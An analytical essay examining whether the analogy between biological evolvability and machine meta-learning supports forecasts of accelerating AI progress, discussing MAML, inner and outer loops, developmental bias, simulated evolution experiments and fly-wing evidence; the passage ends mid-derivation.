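# Where the analogy between biological evolvability and machine meta-learning breaks down

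## Evolvability, meta-learning and the argument from one to the other

Evolvability is the capacity of a line of descent to produce heritable variation that natural selection can use. Meta-learning is training that improves how a machine-learning system learns, not just what it knows. In both, a slow process changes how well a faster one works. The argument from one to the other is that evolution sped up when living things became better at evolving, so machine progress will speed up now that machines are becoming better at learning.

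### Mutation, selection and what lies between them

A fruit fly inherits its genes as DNA, and copying DNA occasionally produces errors, called mutations. Most mutations have no effect on the fly or harm it. A few let it leave more offspring than its neighbours. The offspring inherit these mutations, which become more common with each generation through natural selection. The process involves no foresight, since mutations arise whether or not they would benefit the fly.

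Mutation changes an organism's DNA, and development turns that DNA into the body that selection acts on. Draghi and Wagner (2008) define the genotype-phenotype map as the rules that relate a genotype (an organism's DNA) to the phenotypes (its body and behaviour) that it can produce. The map determines what a mutation does. Halder and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995, when they switched on a gene called *eyeless* in the wrong tissues and grew extra eyes on flies' wings, legs and antennae. The eyes had a cornea, pigment and photoreceptors, and they responded electrically to light. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) opens with this case because one signal sets off the construction of the whole eye. When the signal appears in a different place, the eye forms there with its working parts still in the right relation to each other.

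Many genes affect several traits at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The map from genes to traits is modular when each gene's effects fall mostly within one functional unit, such as the eye, and seldom cross into another. Selection can then improve one part without spoiling the rest. The mammalian neck may lack this modularity. Birds differ widely in their number of neck vertebrae, whereas almost every mammal has seven, however long its neck. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, cite biologist Frietson Galis's suggestion that developmental changes that alter the number in mammals also harm other traits.

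Developmental bias is the tendency of development to produce some variants more readily than others. Richard Dawkins built a toy version of it in the 1980s. His program drew branching figures called biomorphs from nine numbers, which served as genes. The user picked a figure, the program drew mutated offspring of it, and the user picked again from those. Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, recalls that when he raised the number of genes to sixteen, with new ones for segmentation and symmetry, he could suddenly breed flowers and butterflies. Only the rules of growth had changed, while mutation and selection worked as before. Biomorphs are therefore good evidence that the rules of growth limit what evolution can reach, but because Dawkins wrote the new rules himself, they provide no evidence that evolution can improve those rules.

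Evolvability is a disposition, which makes it awkward to measure. Wagner and Altenberg distinguish variation, the differences present among individuals in a population, from variability, the propensity to vary. They compare variability to solubility, which salt has even when it is dry. Evolvability is a disposition of the same kind. It requires only that some small fraction of mutations be improvements, not that mutations be directed toward improvement.

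The word has been used in other ways too, and Gallagher counts five in the doctoral thesis *Evolvability* (2009). Much of the disagreement arises from differences in timescale. Pélabon and colleagues explain that over a few generations, evolvability depends mostly on the genetic variance a population already has, while over very long periods it depends on changes in development. An argument about evolution speeding up must use the long-term sense, because genetic variance rises and falls as gene frequencies shift.

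Early attempts to evolve computer programs showed that mutation and selection do not guarantee evolvability. In the 1950s Friedberg mutated the code of programs and kept the better ones. As Wagner and Altenberg recount, the mutations in effect randomised what the programs did, so selection could not build on earlier improvements. Koza succeeded in 1992 with programs represented as trees, whose branches he recombined. Both men used variation and selection, but they represented programs differently, so random changes had different effects.

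### Inner and outer loops

In meta-learning, the fast process is the inner loop, which adapts a system to one task or environment. The slow process is the outer loop, which changes how the inner loop adapts.

Suppose a small neural network has to draw a wave after seeing only ten points on it. Waves differ in height and in where they start, and each is a separate task. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers its output depends on, in whatever direction reduces the error on the ten points. From random starting weights this takes many adjustments, and ten points are too few to determine the curve. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) used an outer loop to find better starting weights.

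Write θ for the starting weights and L for the error on one wave. The inner loop takes a step:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then measures the error at θ′ on new points from the same wave. It adds up this error over many waves, shifts θ to reduce the total, and repeats the process with other waves.

So the outer loop reduces the error *after* adaptation. The starting weights need to lie where a step or two is enough to fit whichever wave comes next, even if they fit no wave well themselves. Finn and colleagues found such weights: their network could fit a new wave from as few as five points, whereas a network they trained in the ordinary way on all the waves together could not.

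The outer objective is the quantity that the outer loop improves. Programmers wrote the wave network's outer objective as a formula, but nobody wrote one for evolution, and biologists can only infer it from what survives. A round is one step of the outer loop. It takes only a moment for the network, but its length for living things depends on which of two ways we use to match biological processes to the loops.

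### Where the ideas came from

*Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (Crother and Murray, 2019) traces the word "evolvability" to 1931, when the naturalist J. Arthur Thomson listed it among the characteristics of living things. He meant little more than the ability to evolve. The theory that this ability can itself evolve began in 1972 with the theoretical biologist Michael Conrad. He argued that some mutations make later mutations more likely to help, and that such a mutation can spread by staying attached to the improvements it makes possible, which geneticists call hitchhiking. *The geometry of evolution* (Conrad, 1990) describes another route, in which a structure may spread because it is reliable and stable, and also happen to be more evolvable.

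Dawkins made the subject popular with "The Evolution of Evolvability", his 1989 chapter on biomorphs. He thinks he was the first to use the phrase, but Crother and Murray found that Braterman had used it a year earlier as the title of an essay on clay minerals and the origin of life. In 1996 Wagner and Altenberg applied programmers' experience of good and bad representations to population genetics, and asked what selective forces, if any, shape the genotype-phenotype map.

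Biology and computing both used the word "evolvability" from early on. Crother and Murray searched Google Scholar for papers from the 1980s that mention it and found 154, of which they classed 150 as machine learning. The figure of 150 is probably too high, since systems engineers, as Gallagher points out, use the word for an unrelated property, a design's tolerance of changing technology.

On the machine side, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed programs that evolve better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above them. Jeff Clune's 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms proposed more broadly that machines should learn their own architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. He was encouraged that Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence once. Clune had already studied evolvability itself. In *Evolvability Search*, Mengistu, Lehman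 and Clune (2016) selected for it directly in a computer, and in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) examined how it can emerge.

Part of the similarity between the two fields exists because people copied mechanisms from one to the other, which makes the similarity weaker evidence than it appears. A copied mechanism may still behave quite differently from the original over the long run.

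### The argument and its disputed premises

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Evolution improved its own ability to evolve.
2. That improvement sped evolution up.
3. Meta-learning does the same for machines.
4. So machine progress will accelerate.

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of improvement, and anyone who claims it must specify whether they measure that rate per round or per year. Adaptability is the expected improvement after a fixed amount of further search, and it can be measured in both fields, whether the search consists of mutations or training steps. Step 4 requires adaptability to keep rising. Suppose an outer loop cuts the number of examples a network needs from 1,000 to 10, so adaptability rises sharply. If the next thousand rounds cut that number only from 10 to 9, the network still learns far faster than it did at the start, but the acceleration is nearly over.

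Biologists dispute both of the premises about evolution. The dispute over premise 1 is mainly about whether selection caused lineages to differ in evolvability, and less about whether they differ. In *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, Andreas Wagner (2022; not the Wagner who wrote with Altenberg) explains that a mutation that alters only evolvability does not benefit the organism that carries it. Such a mutation can spread only through the effects of later mutations. This process is called second-order selection, the selection of a trait for the later adaptations it makes possible, and it works only under restrictive conditions.

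His example is the mutator, a mutation that damages DNA repair and so raises the mutation rate. When the bacterium *E. coli* enters a new environment, a mutator may produce a beneficial mutation and hitchhike to high frequency with it. This is a small case of lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent replace others according to how well they adapt. The mutator seldom stays common, because once the population fits its environment, nearly every new mutation is harmful and selection removes the mutator. In species that reproduce sexually, the reshuffling of genes may separate the mutator from its beneficial mutation before the mutator has spread at all.

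Wagner thinks that selection can raise evolvability through mutations that also have an immediate benefit. He and his colleagues evolved a yellow fluorescent protein in bacteria for four generations under strong, weak or no selection for yellow, and then selected every population for green. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved green fluorescence faster and reached a higher level of it. Some of their mutations had made the protein fold more reliably, which immediately made it brighter and also let it tolerate further mutations. Evolvability did increase, but at least partly through ordinary selection for present success, and the experiment tested only one protein in a laboratory. Wagner says there is still little experimental evidence on whether evolvability is an adaptation.

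Premise 2 requires a causal link between evolvability and the pace of evolution, which is hard to isolate in nature. Plant groups whose flowers have a left and a right side, such as orchids, contain many more species than groups with radial flowers. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in form since the Jurassic. Either pattern might come from differences in evolvability or in selection, and Pélabon and colleagues list both cases as unresolved. Whether evolution as a whole has sped up is a separate question. Gallagher argues from computer simulations, which fail to evolve anything like the complexity of life when they contain only variation, inheritance and selection. He infers that some ingredient is missing and that research on evolvability is the best hope of finding it. He may be right, but complex life could require an ingredient that doesn't make evolution keep accelerating.

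### The rule for judging a difference

A difference between a lineage of flies and a neural network damages the argument only if it changes the conclusion. Flies run on carbon chemistry and networks on silicon, but that is irrelevant if adaptability keeps rising round after round in both. The length of a round matters in some cases. Rounds of one second instead of one century multiply the pace by a constant, which is not acceleration. But if each round takes longer than the one before, a rise measured per round can disappear when measured per year, and then the difference matters.

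Some differences favour machine meta-learning. Second-order selection is weak in nature, whereas a programmer can include later learning in the outer objective, as Finn and colleagues did. The biological doubts about premise 1 would then not apply to machines. But the forecast would also have less support from the history of life, because it would rest on an explicit objective that evolution never had.

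## Deciding which biological loop matches which machine loop

Meta-learning has two loops, and biology has three processes that could be matched to them. An animal learns during its life. Mutation and selection change the genes of its lineage over generations. The genotype-phenotype map changes even more slowly, which alters the effects of later mutations. Anyone comparing biology with meta-learning has to pick two of these three processes, and writers have picked different pairs.

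In matching A, learning within a lifetime is the inner loop and genetic evolution is the outer loop. In matching B, mutation and selection over generations are the inner loop, and the outer loop is change in the genotype-phenotype map that persists because lineages differ in adaptability. It is easy to switch between the matchings by mistake because mutation and selection are the outer loop in A and the inner loop in B.

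### Matching A: genes that prepare an animal to learn

Debates about AI mostly use matching A, which resembles the way engineers train networks. Hinton and Nowlan simulated it in 1987. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes a simplified version in which each individual inherits a string of 20 bits and randomly changes some of them during its life. Those changes affect its fitness, but its offspring inherit only the original string. Similarly, methods like the wave network's discard the adjusted weights once the inner loop has fitted a task, and keep only a measure of how the final performance depended on the starting weights.

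Engineers still build systems on this pattern. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), the outer loop selects network architectures. Each network starts every episode with random weights and adjusts them as rewards arrive, and its average reward is the fitness of its architecture. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) uses the term "genotype" for an AI agent's prompts, tool descriptions, skills and worked examples. The genotype's fitness depends on how well, how cheaply and how quickly the agent performs.

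Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models matching A mathematically with an imaginary species of bird. Each generation meets different predators, so the chicks must learn to recognise them, and each failure carries a probability ε of death. A chick that fails f times survives to adulthood with probability (1 − ε)^f. If ε is 5%, a chick that fails twice has about a 90% chance of surviving and one that fails ten times has about a 60% chance, even if both end up recognising every predator. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning, whereas Finn, Abbeel and Levine's method scores only the performance at the end. A 2019 variant called MAML++ fits the birds better because it adds up the performance at every step.

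Grimmer also derives how such a lineage evolves. If x is its average genotype and F its fitness, then one generation later the average is:

x′ = x + σ²∇log F(x) + noise

The wave network's step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), has the same form as the evolutionary step. The sign differs because selection raises fitness and training lowers error, and the genetic variance σ² replaces the step size α. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, genes that vary continuously, and a small variance.

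The equation contains only present fitness. A lineage that follows it can evolve faster learners, but no term rewards a genotype for making later mutations more useful. Matching A can therefore be worked out in full without mentioning evolvability. In a footnote, Grimmer extends the reasoning to AI forecasts, arguing that if machines also designed their own architectures and training environments, people would drop out of the design process and AI would improve itself recursively. The history of evolvability is not evidence for this forecast, though it may still come true.

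### Matching B: lineages that become better at evolving

Evolvability belongs to matching B because it concerns how well a lineage evolves, not how well its members learn. Bacteria have no brains, but a lineage of them may still evolve well. We also can't infer what mutations do to crows from how clever crows are.

Two recent AI systems have the structure of B. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the inner loop revises an AI agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code around its language model) for K rounds on one task, following a fixed "blueprint" for making revisions. The outer loop changes the blueprint so that later revisions work better, and scores each blueprint only by the best result it eventually produces on each task.

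In *FreeEvolve* (2026), the outer loop improves a "skill", the instructions a coding agent follows to run an evolutionary search. A skill can't be scored directly, so the outer loop runs whole searches with it and scores the results. A mutation that alters only evolvability also has no immediate effect on fitness, but a lineage can't run trial searches and has to survive until the benefit arrives.

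The argument for acceleration switches from matching B to matching A. Its biological premises, that evolution became better at evolving and sped up as a result, belong to B. Its machine premise usually rests on methods like the wave network's, which fit A. Animals that learn quickly are good evidence that an outer loop can produce good learners, but not that evolution improved its own ability to evolve. Staying within B requires machine examples such as the harness systems, where the inner loop is itself a search through designs.

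Mixing the matchings also causes errors about inheritance and time. Under A, evolution discards what the inner loop finds, leaving aside human culture, whose role is disputed. This isn't true under B, where the inner loop finds mutations that descendants inherit. A round is one generation under A, but under B it lasts as long as a changed map takes to spread through competition between lineages, which may be a great many generations. A trend measured per round under A therefore can't be carried over to B.

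### One notation for both

Let x be what the outer loop passes to the inner loop, such as a network's starting weights or a founding genotype, including the genes that shape development. Let e be a task or an environment. Sₑ(x) is the result of one step of search in e, and Sₑᵏ(x) is the result of k steps. Lₑ is the error, or loss, in e, and Fₑ is the fitness in e. E[ ] is the average over environments and over chance events during the search.

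The meta-learning objective is the expected loss after k learning steps:

Mₖ(x) = E[Lₑ(Sₑᵏ(x))]

The corresponding quantity for a lineage is the expected fitness of its descendants after k generations:

Aₖ(x) = E[Fₑ(Sₑᵏ(x))]

If we count fitness as negative loss, Aₖ = −Mₖ. For the wave network, x = θ, k = 1 and Sₑ(θ) = θ − α∇Lₑ(θ). S is a step of learning in an animal's life under matching A, and a generation of mutation and selection under matching B.

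Aₖ includes the lineage's starting fitness, A₀, so adaptability in the sense of improvement is Aₖ − A₀. A lineage that already suits most environments scores well on Aₖ without improving, so the two measures agree only when lineages start with equal fitness. The choice of k also matters, because a lineage with small, safe mutations may lead after ten generations and trail after a thousand. In nature, fitness depends on competitors, which also evolve, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

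*Quality Evolvability ES* (Katona, Franks and Walker, 2021) lists three ways programmers measure evolvability: how much fitter offspring are than their parents, how varied the offspring's behaviour is, and how novel that behaviour is. Only the first resembles Aₖ. A population of robots in a maze with one open side can score highly for variety by wandering in all directions outside it, without learning to navigate.

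Meta-learning and evolution also average over environments differently. A meta-learning program can test the same starting weights on many tasks at once and return to old tasks later. A lineage, as Katona and colleagues point out, may meet its environments one after another, and it can lose the ability to adapt to an earlier one with no check to reveal the loss.

### Evolvability as generalisation

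A difficulty for Matching B is that selection acts on present fitness, while Aₖ may concern environments that no ancestor has met. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, propose that learning theory can resolve this. They argue that evolvability is to evolution as generalisation is to learning.

Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training data. A network trained on thousands of photographs of cats can recognise a new cat because it shares regularities with the old ones. This requires no foresight. In the biological version, past environments are the training data and new environments are the test.

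Suppose one lineage of animals has separate genes for the lengths of the left and right legs, and another has a single gene for both (Katona and colleagues also use legs as an example). The best leg length has varied between past environments, but equal legs were always better than unequal ones. Selection can favour the shared gene immediately, because fewer offspring are born with unequal legs. If a new environment then rewards legs longer than any ancestor had, one mutation to the shared gene lengthens both. This lineage adapts faster without any foresight, because equal legs are still better, as they were in past environments. Kounios (2020), in *The evolution of evolvability*, accordingly treats evolvability as a side effect of selection for other things.

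*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) explains why learning can do more than ordinary optimisation. Optimisation improves a solution directly, whereas learning improves a model of what good solutions have in common, which can then generate new ones. Selection on a trait resembles optimisation, while selection on the development that produces the trait resembles learning. The model can be improved simply by changing one connection slightly and keeping the change if the result is better. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) supports this idea with simulated gene networks that came to produce useful combinations of traits they had never been selected for.

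A network can also overfit, meaning it memorises its training data and does badly on new data. Kouvaris and colleagues argue that selection tends toward the same fault, because it favours development that reliably produces the currently successful body and so removes variation that might be useful later.

A regularity may also stop holding. Kounios explains that monkeys' forelimbs and hindlimbs are about equally long and vary together, so a mutation that lengthens one pair tends to lengthen the other. This link is weaker in humans, who have long legs, and in other apes, which have long arms. Young and colleagues, whose measurements Kounios cites, suggest that the link loosened in an ancestor of the apes, letting arms and legs evolve separately. If so, the ape lineage became more evolvable by losing a regularity that suited monkeys.

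Watson and colleagues raise an objection to their own position: if development merely comes to fit past environments, that looks like conventional evolution, not the evolution of evolvability. The best reply is to test a lineage in environments it has not evolved in, as programmers test a network on withheld data. If the lineage adapts faster there than one without its history, its evolvability has increased. This reply works for related environments, but the thesis gives no reason to expect an advantage in environments that share nothing with the past.

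The thesis therefore explains how evolution could improve its own ability to evolve without second-order selection. It offers less support for acceleration, because once development has captured what a family of environments has in common, further experience of that family adds little, and Aₖ levels off.

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) brings the thesis closer to a claim about acceleration. As a neural network grows, its error on new data rises until the network is just large enough to memorise all its training data, and then falls again, contrary to statisticians' earlier expectation that a network with far more parameters than its data required would only memorise. Frank infers that larger gene-regulatory networks should also generalise better, so yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than yeast. Lineages would then accumulate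 solutions to whole classes of problems instead of one problem at a time.

So far this is a prediction, and the article contains no new data. It also seems to conflict with the simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, in which pressure for fewer or weaker connections improved generalisation. Both could be right, since a large network may consist mostly of weak connections, but biologists would look for evolvability in different places depending on which idea they followed. Frank also assumes that natural selection, like the gradient-based training of neural networks, tends to find simple solutions. Grimmer's equation gives some support to the comparison with gradients, but only for asexual lineages with little variance.

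### Evolving better mutations without a separate outer loop

Simulating matching B does not require a purpose-built outer loop. Grefenstette (1999) and Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found that simulated populations become more evolvable when their goals keep changing. In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans and Witkowski (2021) proposed using this effect for meta-learning. They argued that a large population evolving in a changing environment already optimises the expected fitness of its descendants. Suppose one genome is fitter than its rival, but half of its offspring carry lethal mutations. A program that keeps only the fittest genome in each generation eliminates the rival at once, while a program that keeps many genomes gives the rival's descendants time to overtake.

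Frans and Witkowski's program gave each genome a share of the population. The lower a genome ranked for fitness, the faster its share shrank. Genomes with larger shares produced more offspring. The program never measured how well a genome's descendants would do. They compared it with a greedy version, in which all the offspring came from the one fittest genome, and with random drift, in which every genome ranked equally.

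In the first experiment, a genome consisted of two numbers, X and R, and its fitness was X. When it reproduced, X changed by a random amount whose typical size was 1.05^R, and R also changed at random. R had no effect on present fitness, but in the large population it rose steadily, and X rose faster and faster. The greedy version was ahead early on but fell behind. R showed no clear trend in the greedy version or under random drift.

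This is acceleration per round, but the rules of the simulation let it continue without limit, because X had no ceiling and a large mutation was as likely as a small one to raise it. In a living body, whose many parts must work together, a large random change is much more likely to do harm than a small one.

In the second experiment, which had a more realistic obstacle, genomes occupied points on a 256 by 256 grid, where small squares of positive fitness lay among points of zero fitness. The squares' fitness values changed every ten generations, but their positions did not. Each genome carried 16 numbers that set how far away its offspring were likely to land. The population evolved to leave many offspring at the parent's position and others 9 or 10 points away, exactly the distance to a neighbouring square. When the fitness values never changed, the population evolved to mutate as little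 as possible.

Frans and Witkowski then moved the evolved genomes to a harder grid, where only a tenth of the squares had high fitness, all far from the centre. Genomes from the changing world found these squares much more often than the others, and those from the unchanging world stayed near the centre. The population in the changing world had in effect learned where high-fitness squares lie, which is generalisation in Watson and Szathmáry's sense, although the spacing of the squares was the same in both worlds.

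The last experiment used a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to reach a goal, which moved every 50 generations. Each genome encoded both a neural network that controlled the arm and the mutation sizes for parts of that network. After 50 generations on a new goal, the evolved population averaged a score of −2.97 (zero is perfect), while a population started from scratch averaged −9.98. But the best genome in the from-scratch population scored −2.24, better than the evolved population's best score of −2.96.

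So the result depends on the measure. The evolved population won on Aₖ, which is an average, but its best and average scores were almost identical, so its genomes hardly varied. Frans and Witkowski suspect that the genomes had stopped mutating a part of the network that was still slightly wrong. Such a population may do well after 50 generations but have little variation left to improve with after 500.

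The experiments show that competition between lineages can act as an outer loop inside a single evolutionary process, but they do not establish how often this happens in nature. The genomes never recombined, so each mutation rule stayed in the same genome as the beneficial mutations it produced, as a mutator does in asexual bacteria such as *E. coli*. The program also kept less fit lineages alive long enough for their advantage to appear.

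Frans and Witkowski hoped to save computation by not running an entire inner loop for every outer step. Five years later, *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* and *FreeEvolve* both run the entire inner loop, which lets their outer loops select directly for later success.

The table matches the parts of meta-learning, with the wave network as the example, to biology under A and B.

| Part | Wave network | Matching A | Matching B |
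|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Adjusting weights to fit one wave | Learning within a lifetime | Mutation and selection over generations |
| One inner step | One adjustment of the weights | One experience that changes behaviour | One generation |
| Task or environment (e) | One wave | The conditions one animal grows up in | One selective environment |
| What the outer loop changes (x) | Starting weights | Genes that affect learning | Genes that shape development, and so the genotype-phenotype map |
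| Outer loop | Adjusting the starting weights over many waves | Mutation and selection over generations | Spread of changed maps because lineages differ in adaptability |
| Written formula for the outer objective | Expected loss after one step (M₁) | **No counterpart** | **No counterpart** |
| Fresh start for each task | Every wave begins from the same θ | Every animal begins from its inherited genes | **No counterpart**: each generation continues from the last |
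| Competitors in the outer loop | **No counterpart**: there is only one θ | Other individuals | Other lineages |
| Development from genes to body | **No counterpart** | Growth of the brain | Growth of the whole body |

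## Comparing what varies: development, architectures and learning rules

Under matching B, the outer loop changes the genotype-phenotype map. The map becomes biased towards useful variants when a random mutation is more likely than before to produce a body that works, even if the mutation rate has not risen.

### Two traits that change together

A bird's beak has an upper and a lower half, and most birds feed badly unless the two match. Suppose each half has its own gene, and each gene also affects the other half with strength b:

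P₁ = G₁ + bG₂

P₂ = G₂ + bG₁

G₁ and G₂ are the values of the two genes. P₁ and P₂ are the lengths of the upper and lower halves, measured from the length of an average beak. The effect of a mutation that adds 1 to G₁ depends on b:

| b | Change in upper half | Change in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When b is 1, the two halves always change together, although the mutations themselves are as random as before.

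Selection can raise b without foresight. Suppose the environment alternates between long-beak periods, when the best beak has both halves at 1, and short-beak periods, when it has both at −1. In a long-beak period, b starts at 0 and both genes stand at 0.2, so both halves are at 0.2. A mutation that raises b to 0.1 moves both halves to 0.22, which is nearer the target, so selection favours it immediately. When a short-beak period begins, selection drives both genes down. Once they reach −0.2, both halves are at −0.22. Raising b to 0.2 moves them to −0.24, again nearer the target.

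The genes G₁ and G₂ rose and then fell, so their values reflect only the latest environment. But b rose both times, because both environments required the halves to match. As with the shared leg gene, a single mutation can then move both halves toward a new target, such as a length of 3.

Raising b also makes it harder for the two halves of the beak to evolve different lengths. Subtracting one equation from the other gives P₁ − P₂ = (1 − b)(G₁ − G₂), which is always zero when b is 1. Skimmers have a longer lower half, which they drag through water to feed. A lineage with b at 1 could not evolve such a beak until b fell. The example assumes that the beak is always short of its target. Once the beak reaches the target, raising b further makes it overshoot, and selection no longer favours the change.

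### Goals that change but keep their parts

Kashtan and Alon tested a richer version of this idea in 2005 by evolving simulated electronic circuits. With a constant goal, the circuits usually became tangled. Even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. With modularly varying goals, which keep changing but always combine the same subgoals, the circuits evolved a module for each subgoal and could quickly rewire the connections between modules.

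Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used this method to study a theory by the biologists Kirschner and Gerhart. The theory of facilitated variation holds that an organism's construction channels random genetic changes in potentially useful directions. In finches, for example, many different mutations can reshape the whole beak by altering the concentration of one growth signal.

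The circuits had four inputs, each 0 or 1, and one of the goals was:

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Every 20 generations, the program switched to a related goal, for instance by replacing one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when the inputs are the same. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the correct output. Other populations evolved toward a single fixed goal.

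After a few thousand generations, circuits from the changing world could often meet the next goal within one generation, with only one or two mutations. Circuits from the fixed world needed about twelve times as many generations. The difference came from what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, a few positions in the genome where one mutation switches a whole module from one job to another. They also found triggers in simulated RNA, a chain molecule that folds on itself. Changing one letter of the evolved chains could open or close an entire loop.

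So far this is only memory, because the circuits' ancestors had already encountered those goals. To test for generalisation, Parter and colleagues mixed the two populations in equal numbers and set goals that were new to both. When the new goal recombined familiar subgoals, descendants of the changing-world population took over in about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one subgoal was itself new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA populations showed no significant difference. When the goal was random, the two populations took over equally often. Chance would give 50%, so the advantage is real but modest, and it disappears outside the family of goals the lineage has encountered.

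The changing-world populations also had less genetic variation than the others. Their advantage came from how mutations would affect each individual rather than from existing genetic differences, so it was evolvability in the long-term sense.

But facilitated variation fell sharply within a few tens of generations when Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and slightly penalised large circuits. Circuits that could adapt quickly usually contained more gates than their current goal required, so selection for smaller circuits removed the extra gates.

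There is some evidence from nature that changing environments favour modules. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* notes that bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones. But the article proposes a different cause of modularity. A single genotype may have to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of one body, and separate modules keep these patterns from interfering with each other. Modules could then evolve even in a constant environment.

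### Gene interactions as associative learning

Parter and colleagues designed their goals by hand to share subgoals. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, asked whether a lineage could find shared structure that nobody had put there as modules. Their model extends the beak example to as many as 100 traits. A list G holds the gene values, and a table B holds the strength of every gene's effect on every other. Development starts with P = G and repeats one step ten times:

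P ← P + tanh(BP) − 0.2P

The function tanh limits how strongly the interactions can act, and the last term makes each trait decay a little at every step. Fitness depends on pairs of traits. For some pairs, as with the beak, fitness is highest when both traits are high or both are low, while for others it is highest when one is high and the other low.

In one version, the 100 traits were the pixels of a small picture of concentric squares, and fitness depended on whether neighbouring pixels matched or differed as they do in the picture. Only the complete picture and its negative satisfy every pair. A lineage easily evolves patches that are correct inside but clash where they meet. Repairing a clash means flipping a whole patch, and most of the single mutations along the way reduce fitness, so the lineage gets stuck on a local fitness peak.

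Every 5,000 generations, Kounios and colleagues randomised G, kept B and restarted evolution on the same problem. The lineage reached a different local peak each time, and selection strengthened the interactions that increased fitness there. Interactions that helped at most peaks accumulated, while those that helped at one peak and hurt at another cancelled out. In associative learning, a neural network similarly learns which features go together by strengthening the connections between units that are often active together.

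After 100 rounds, B resembled the rules for neighbouring pixels. By round 1,600 it also linked distant pixels that no rule connected, in a way that matched the whole picture. Kounios and colleagues compared the evolved map with a direct one, in which each gene controls one trait. The evolved map reached the complete picture or its negative from all 1,000 random starting points, while the direct map reached neither in 1,000 attempts.

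A second version, with 40 traits and random rules for the pairs, is harder because no body can satisfy every rule. The evolved map reached high peaks more reliably than the direct map, but they were no higher than the best the direct map found. The benefit of learning therefore depended on how consistent the rules were with one another.

Both versions tested the lineage on the same problem it had evolved on, so the experiment demonstrates generalisation to new solutions, not to new environments. The program also approximated selection on B rather than simulating each mutation. At the end of each round, it tried one small increase and one small decrease in each interaction, to stand for the combined effect of about 10,000 mutations, and kept any change that helped, however slightly. In a real population, chance can outweigh benefits that small. Kounios and colleagues do show that selection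 for present fitness can improve a map in principle, but the improvement levels off once every starting point leads to the best body.

### The evidence from fly wings

Simulations can't show whether bias of this kind has steered evolution in nature. The best-known evidence that it has comes from fly wings. In 2017, David Houle and colleagues compared the effects of new mutations on wing shape in one fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, with the differences that had evolved among 112 species over 40 million years. The aspects of wing shape that mutations altered most had also diverged most among the species.

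A shortage of mutations is unlikely to have limited how the wings evolved, although that is the obvious explanation. If mutations had spread by chance alone, the variance among species should have grown each generation by twice the variance that mutation adds. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* reports that the species differ about 10,000 times less than this. Even in the aspects of wing shape that vary least, mutation supplied far more variation than evolution used.

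Brändén and De Lisle (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*. They put each fly in a vial with a brown-eyed competitor and a brown-eyed mate, and used the offspring's eye colour to count how many were its own. Flies with unusual wings left fewer offspring, and the effect was much stronger in males. Yet wing shape probably mattered little in a small vial. They infer that mutations that change the wing also tend to harm other traits, so selection removes them for reasons unrelated to flight. Mutations with large effects on wings would also have larger side effects, which fits their finding that selection was strongest on the most variable aspects of shape.

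This could account for how little wings have changed, but the calculation works best for a breeding population of about 140 flies, and some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. It also doesn't explain why some aspects of wing shape vary more than others, which Brändén and De Lisle think is more likely due to development.

Another possibility is that selection shaped development until mutations tended to produce the kinds of wing that could survive selection. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships* calls this the congruence hypothesis and contrasts it with the hypothesis that genetic constraints explain the pattern. The study found that variation and divergence were positively correlated at every level it examined. Both hypotheses predict such a correlation, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for either.

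Development appears to be biased, and the bias is very old. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* measured it in the fly *Sepsis punctum*, whose ancestors separated from those of fruit flies about 64 million years ago. The bias accounted for 76% of the pattern of mutational variation in *D. melanogaster* and 38% of the pattern of divergence among fruit-fly species. This is strong evidence that development influences which variants appear. But a bias that has changed so little in 64 million years can't have improved much in that time, so it is poor evidence that evolution keeps improving its own ability to evolve.

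### Starting weights and architectures

On the machine side, the outer loop may change a network's starting weights, its architecture or its learning rule.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine's 2017 method, known as MAML, changes the starting weights. For the wave network, write L* for the error on new points after the inner step θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Calculus shows how that error depends on θ:

∇[L*(θ′)] = (I − α∇²L(θ))∇L*(θ′)

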